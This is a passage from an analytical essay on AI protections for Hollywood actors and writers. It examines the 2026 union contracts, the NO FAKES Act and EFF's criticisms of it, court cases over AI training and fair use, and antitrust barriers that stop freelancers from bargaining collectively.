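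The union also strengthened its position in a future strike. Under the 2023 terms, a studio could keep using a replica during a strike if the actor had already agreed to that use. SAG-AFTRA had told members that this would not weaken a strike, but it negotiated a change anyway. Studios now cannot use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. This may prove the most valuable of the fixes, because a strike gives the union little leverage if studios can replace its members with digital copies.

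A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer agrees in writing to the contract's protections, including arbitration. Studios must also restrict access to replicas and make reasonable efforts to keep them secure.

Other additions are weaker. A producer must have an "articulable business reason" for requesting a scan but does not have to volunteer it to the actor. On AI training, the actors got nearly the same notice clause as the writers, covering licenses of their performances. Like the writers, they got no share of the licensing money.

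### The 2026 test for synthetic performers

Observers had expected the union to demand what the industry called a "Tilly Tax". It would have required a producer using a synthetic performer to pay a fund what a union member would have earned in the role, removing much of the saving. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter because studios did not yet use synthetic performers. The studios had given the writers a similar reason for delay in 2023.

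The studios agreed instead to a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They said they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The producer has to show this value over both a live actor and a digital replica. If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than a human actor's pay.

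Crabtree-Ireland defends the test mainly by comparing synthetic performers with replicas. He told TheWrap that producers usually justify synthetic performers by pointing to scenes that are too dangerous or physically impossible for a person. But a replica can do nearly everything a synthetic performer can, and producers must get the actor's consent and pay them. He expected bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which producers would have to fit into their shooting schedules, and he thought uncertainty about the outcome would itself deter them.

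This is a reasonable argument for the stunt scene. It is less convincing for a small part that a synthetic performer could fill cheaply, because the contract does not define "significant additional value". The phrase refers to value to the film, which suggests that saving money should not count, but a studio could argue that the savings paid for a better film. An arbitrator would have to decide. The writers' contract is firmer because it sets the fee a studio owes when it gives a writer an AI draft. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, welcomed the chance to work out the rules on real projects, but expected that the next contract might need a more concrete test.

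Chuck Slavin, a background actor who ran for union president in 2025, told the Miami Herald that the deal "normalizes the use of AI replicas and synthetic performers" when it should have drawn a firm line. According to RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026), other critics thought the test was too vague to hold up and disliked giving up the right to strike over AI until 2030 while the technology was changing so quickly. The union's president, Sean Astin, called the deal very strong in SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). According to the union's magazine, the studios proposed the four-year term, and the union accepted it only after the studios made the extra year worthwhile.

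The deal also merges two pension plans, a change members had wanted for years, so a vote for the contract was not necessarily a vote for its AI terms. Members ratified the deal on June 4 with 91.42 percent in favor. RedShark News reported turnout of 19.3 percent, so fewer than one in five eligible members voted yes.

The actors had also negotiated from a weaker position than in 2023. In the World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026), Marc Wells called the year's contracts a surrender and rejected the Hollywood Reporter's explanation that entertainment workers could not risk another strike while jobs were disappearing. But that explanation is plausible, because a studio with fewer productions loses less when actors walk out, and an actor who has barely worked for a year has less to live on during a strike.

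## Where contracts stop: rights over likeness and AI training

The Hollywood contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and the developers of the leading AI models have not signed. The contracts require a studio that scans an actor to get her consent and pay her, but they don't apply to a stranger who clones her voice from a trailer or an outside company that trains a model on the film.

The strongest objection to relying on labor contracts came from the writers' union, a week after its strike ended. John August raised it on October 4, 2023, speaking for the WGA West at a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) roundtable, and published his remarks as *Speaking to the FTC about generative AI* (August, 2023). He credited the new protections to a strong union and a strike of nearly five months, but said that most of the country's writers and artists have no union. The deal also covered only film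 and television studios. The guild had no contract with companies like Google, Facebook and OpenAI, which were doing most of the real work in AI.

August wanted public policy to fill the gap. He described the scraping of writers' work as theft and said that imitating a writer's style without consent might count as unfair competition. Since then, the unions have put much of their effort into two other remedies, both of which EFF opposes: a federal right over digital replicas and a rule requiring AI developers to license the copyrighted work they train on.

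### What the NO FAKES Act would do

The NO FAKES Act would let every person, famous or not, control the use of realistic digital replicas of themselves. The May 2026 bill was its fourth introduction in about three years, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee then amended the bill, and the provisions below come from the amended version, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

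The right is a form of property. A living person cannot sell it outright but can license it, exclusively or not, for up to ten years at a time. The license must be in writing and include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses, the same phrase as in the actors' contract. After the person dies, the right passes to their heirs, who can hold it for up to 70 years if they keep using it.

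The bill allows lawsuits against anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorized replica and anyone who offers a tool designed mainly to copy particular people without permission. It exempts news, biography, commentary, satire and parody, within limits.

Most disputes would begin with a notice to a website. Suppose a comedian posts a video in which a replica of a film star reads out bad reviews of his movies, and the star's lawyer sends a notice even though the video is a parody. To stay protected from liability, the site must take the video down and block later uploads of the same file. To have it restored, the comedian must sign a statement before a notary, under penalty of perjury, provide his address and agree that the star can sue him in federal court. The site may then restore the video after at least 14 days, unless the star sues.

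*Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) describes that last step as automatic if nobody sues. But the committee's text applies only when the site "opts to" restore the video, so a cautious site could leave it down.

The bill is not law. Donaldson reported that the committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026, though some senators worried about its effect on legitimate speech. On September 30 Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). It was still pending on November 21.

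### Trendacosta's objections, checked against the bill

Trendacosta's July 2025 essay addressed an earlier version of the bill. The sponsors have since added the procedure for contesting a takedown, but most of what she criticized remains.

Her first objection was to the rules on tools. She accepted that they cover only tools with little purpose beyond making unauthorized copies, but said this would not reassure developers whose tools could be taken offline because of an allegation alone. The committee's text protects makers of general-purpose software from liability for what users do with it. But to keep its own protection, an app store must still remove a tool named in a valid notice before any court has reviewed it.

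She also objected to filters, writing that copyright filters already flag lawful uses and that the bill would make filtering a legal duty. In June 2026, Trendacosta (2026) went further in *Tell Congress*, saying platforms would essentially have to look for anything that might be a replica. That overstates the duty in the committee's version, which covers only later uploads that match the digital fingerprint of a file already named in a notice. The bill otherwise imposes no general duty to monitor. But her broader worry about over-removal is sound, because a site that makes no good-faith effort to comply risks up to $750,000 per work, and the bill sets no penalty for removing a lawful parody.

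Trendacosta argued in 2026 that the remedies for bad-faith takedowns were too weak to deter a malicious sender. The sender of a false notice would owe at least $25,000, a substantial penalty, but the comedian would have to go to court to collect it. A year earlier, she had written that the parody exemption was likewise of little use to someone who could not afford to litigate.

Her point about anonymity needs no such qualification. A person who claims to have found an unauthorized replica can get a court clerk to issue a subpoena for the uploader's identity without a judge's review. The applicant must swear to the purpose of the request but does not have to prove that the video broke the law. Trendacosta said people already use a similar copyright procedure to unmask their critics.

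In 2025 she also argued that the cost of compliance would protect the largest platforms from new competitors, and that Congress should first see how the Take It Down Act, a new law on intimate images, worked in practice.

In 2026, Trendacosta made the objection most relevant to the strikes. She wrote that the bill creates a property right rather than a privacy right, and that studios and record labels would almost certainly require artists to sign it away. EFF had made the same argument about bargaining power and training rights, and she now applied it to likeness under her own name.

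The ban on outright sale and the ten-year limit address part of this concern. But under the bill, a label could still make a ten-year exclusive license a condition of a singer's first contract. The label could then authorize replicas of her for the uses the license describes. Even without such a license, the bill lets a label with an exclusive recording contract sue over replicas of its artist.

The bill's limits on licenses do not apply to union actors whose collective bargaining agreement covers digital replicas. The union's rules apply instead, and they generally require new consent for each film. Everyone else gets the bill's minimum terms, which are weaker.

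### Why SAG-AFTRA supports it

SAG-AFTRA wants the bill because it would apply to people who never hired the actor. The union's petition page, *Support the NO FAKES Act*, points out that the Take It Down Act lets people remove intimate images but doesn't address other kinds of AI exploitation. That is a fair reply to Trendacosta's advice to wait. Waiting might show how often people abuse takedowns under the earlier law, but it wouldn't help an actor whose cloned voice is being used to sell insurance.

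The union's members appear to care about this. Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*, reported on their open letter to Congress just before the committee vote. Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, argued in the New York Times that existing copyright and licensing principles should extend to AI copies (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). Lourd's company would probably gain from a market in licensed likenesses, because agencies earn commissions on their clients' deals.

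Rep. Salazar's office published a list of the bill's supporters that includes the AFL-CIO, the main US labor federation, as well as Disney, the Motion Picture Association, YouTube and OpenAI. Trendacosta had suspected that some technology giants accepted the bill because smaller rivals would struggle to comply. But a platform might also want a clear procedure that protects it from lawsuits. Studios and actors both lose when a stranger fakes a film star, so they agree on preventing that, but they may still disagree about how to divide the income from authorized replicas.

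The bill would do little about synthetic performers that resemble nobody in particular, such as Tilly Norwood, because it covers only replicas that people can readily identify as a real individual. The contract's weak test is still the main protection for background actors and others who fear that such performers will replace them.

### What the writers' guild wants on AI training

August told the FTC that training on writers' work was "theft, not fair use", and the guild has pressed that view ever since. According to the WGA's list of its policy work, the guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, on December 11, 2024, asking them to stop AI theft of writers' work. It made sense to ask the studios because a copyright owner can sue an AI developer, while a screenwriter who owns no copyright usually cannot.

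The guild also backed California's AB 412, introduced in February 2025, which would require AI developers to tell copyright owners how their material was used in training. The bill does not require a license, but owners have little chance of charging for their work if they cannot find out whether a model was trained on it.

In November 2025 the WGA joined SAG-AFTRA and others in a brief supporting Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a company that had used material from Reuters' legal database to train a research tool. The district court had ruled that this was not fair use, and the unions asked the appeals court to agree. In October 2026 the WGA West joined two more briefs, supporting the New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI. The Directors Guild and a musicians' union also signed one of them.

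Trendacosta's essays on NO FAKES do not discuss training licenses, but her colleagues at EFF have argued against requiring them. In a February 2025 essay, Tori Noble argued that a license requirement would entrench the largest companies, because a developer needs billions of works, cannot identify all their owners and could not afford to pay them at current prices unless it was already very large. Mullin (2025) made a similar objection to the disclosure bill in *California's A.B. 412*, calling it an impossible standard that could crush startups.

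The objection is weaker against a disclosure requirement. Matching a huge collection of files to copyright records would take a lot of work, but a legislature could exempt small developers or require them to answer only when an owner asks. Neither change would do much to reduce the cost of licenses.

### The courts and market dilution

US courts have not settled whether AI training is fair use. They weigh four factors, including how the copying affects the market for the original work, and they have disagreed about what counts as an effect on that market.

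Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 spy novels, and people use it to produce new ones that copy no one's sentences. On the traditional view, a novelist who loses sales to the new books has lost them to ordinary competition. Under the "market dilution" theory, her loss counts against the developer, because it copied her novel to build a model that floods her market with competing books.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about whether competition from AI output can make training infringing. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was highly transformative and rejected the competition argument, according to an EFF essay on Techdirt. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced the evidence they needed. But he also wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances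 because of its "potential to flood the market", Lawfare reported.

The US Copyright Office had backed a similar theory in a draft report that spring. In Senate testimony in July, Lee (2025) disagreed with Chhabria's suggestion and called it dicta, remarks that were not needed to decide the case and do not bind other courts. Lee advised Congress to wait for the more than 40 other pending lawsuits. According to EFF, some AI copyright cases moved to appeals courts that year.

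EFF's main reply to the dilution theory is that competition alone is not copyright infringement. In August 2026 EFF argued that the theory would let publishers veto any work that might compete with theirs, even one in the same genre that copies nothing protected. It also compared the alarm over AI with Hollywood's old campaign against the videotape recorder. The legal argument is much better than the historical one. Videotape recorders couldn't write films, so their history is little help in judging whether a model could drive down writers' pay.

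*Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (McSherry and Noble, 2026) announced an EFF brief in the OpenAI litigation on October 30, 2026. McSherry and Noble wrote that the outcome would affect billions of people whom neither side represents, including researchers, journalists and people with disabilities. The WGA West joined its second brief for the Times the same day.

### Who would collect the license fees

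Higher courts can decide whether training is fair use and whether dilution counts as harm, but they will not decide how a studio divides a license fee with its writers, which is a contract dispute. A person could agree with the guild on the law and still share EFF's doubts about who would be paid.

If the courts require licenses for training, the studios will collect the fees for the scripts they own, and the 2026 contract guarantees writers no share. The guild's strategy still makes sense, because if training is fair use, developers can train without a license and there may be no fee to share. August told the FTC that writers who owned no copyright had won payments for the reuse of their work through decades of bargaining. A victory for the Times could give the studios something valuable to sell, but the WGA would still have to win a share of the proceeds, and its next full chance to do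 so is in 2030.

Artists who own their copyrights would have a more direct claim, but it may not be worth much. In *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers*, Slater (2025) uses the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on more than two billion pictures. One of the main companies behind it was worth about $1 billion. Dividing that entire amount among the artists would have given them a one-time payment of about 50 cents per picture. Slater, who used to work on public policy at Google, expects intermediaries such as Disney, Getty and Meta to take most of any fees actually paid.

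His calculation is useful for ordinary pictures on the web, but a company might pay far more for professional scripts, which are scarcer. He is more convincing when he argues that licensing would not stop automation, since a studio with a fully licensed model has just as much reason to replace an illustrator. Brookings similarly argues that the deeper conflict is between content owners and their own workers, and that copyright law cannot resolve it.

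Noble (2025) likewise wrote in *Two Courts Rule On Generative AI and Fair Use* that copyright was not designed to deal with unfair labor practices. That is reasonable, but it leaves an illustrator without a union no remedy.

### Freelancers and antitrust law

August told the FTC that writers and other artists are best thought of as tiny businesses competing to sell their work. Antitrust law tends to treat freelancers the same way, so they cannot simply bargain as a group like the WGA. The Sherman Act forbids competing businesses from agreeing on prices. Congress exempted employees who organize, but the exemption does not clearly cover independent contractors. If 50 freelance illustrators agreed to refuse any contract with an AI training clause, their clients could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

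Even people with little money or power face this risk. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees.

The PRO Act, which passed the House in 2021 but not the Senate, would have counted many freelancers as employees, giving them the right to bargain under federal labor law. Some freelancers opposed it because they feared that clients would stop hiring them.

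Another proposal would still treat freelancers as businesses but exempt them from antitrust law for particular negotiations. The Protect Working Musicians Act of 2023 would have let independent musicians bargain together with large streaming platforms and AI developers, and refuse as a group to license their music. Congress did not pass it, but its design answers August's objection unusually well, since it would have let artists with no employer negotiate directly with AI companies.

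Courts might also widen the existing exemption. In 2022 a federal appeals court protected jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race in a protest over pay, even though they were independent contractors, because the dispute was about payment for their labor. An illustrator negotiating her fee for a new book cover could make a similar argument. The argument would probably be harder to make for a license to train AI on pictures she has already drawn, because the license looks more like a sale of property than payment for work.

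Slater suggests using antitrust law against the buyers instead. He notes that the government blocked the merger of Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster, which it said would have lowered authors' advances. Blocking mergers would leave a freelancer with more publishers to approach, but she would still have to negotiate the AI clause alone.
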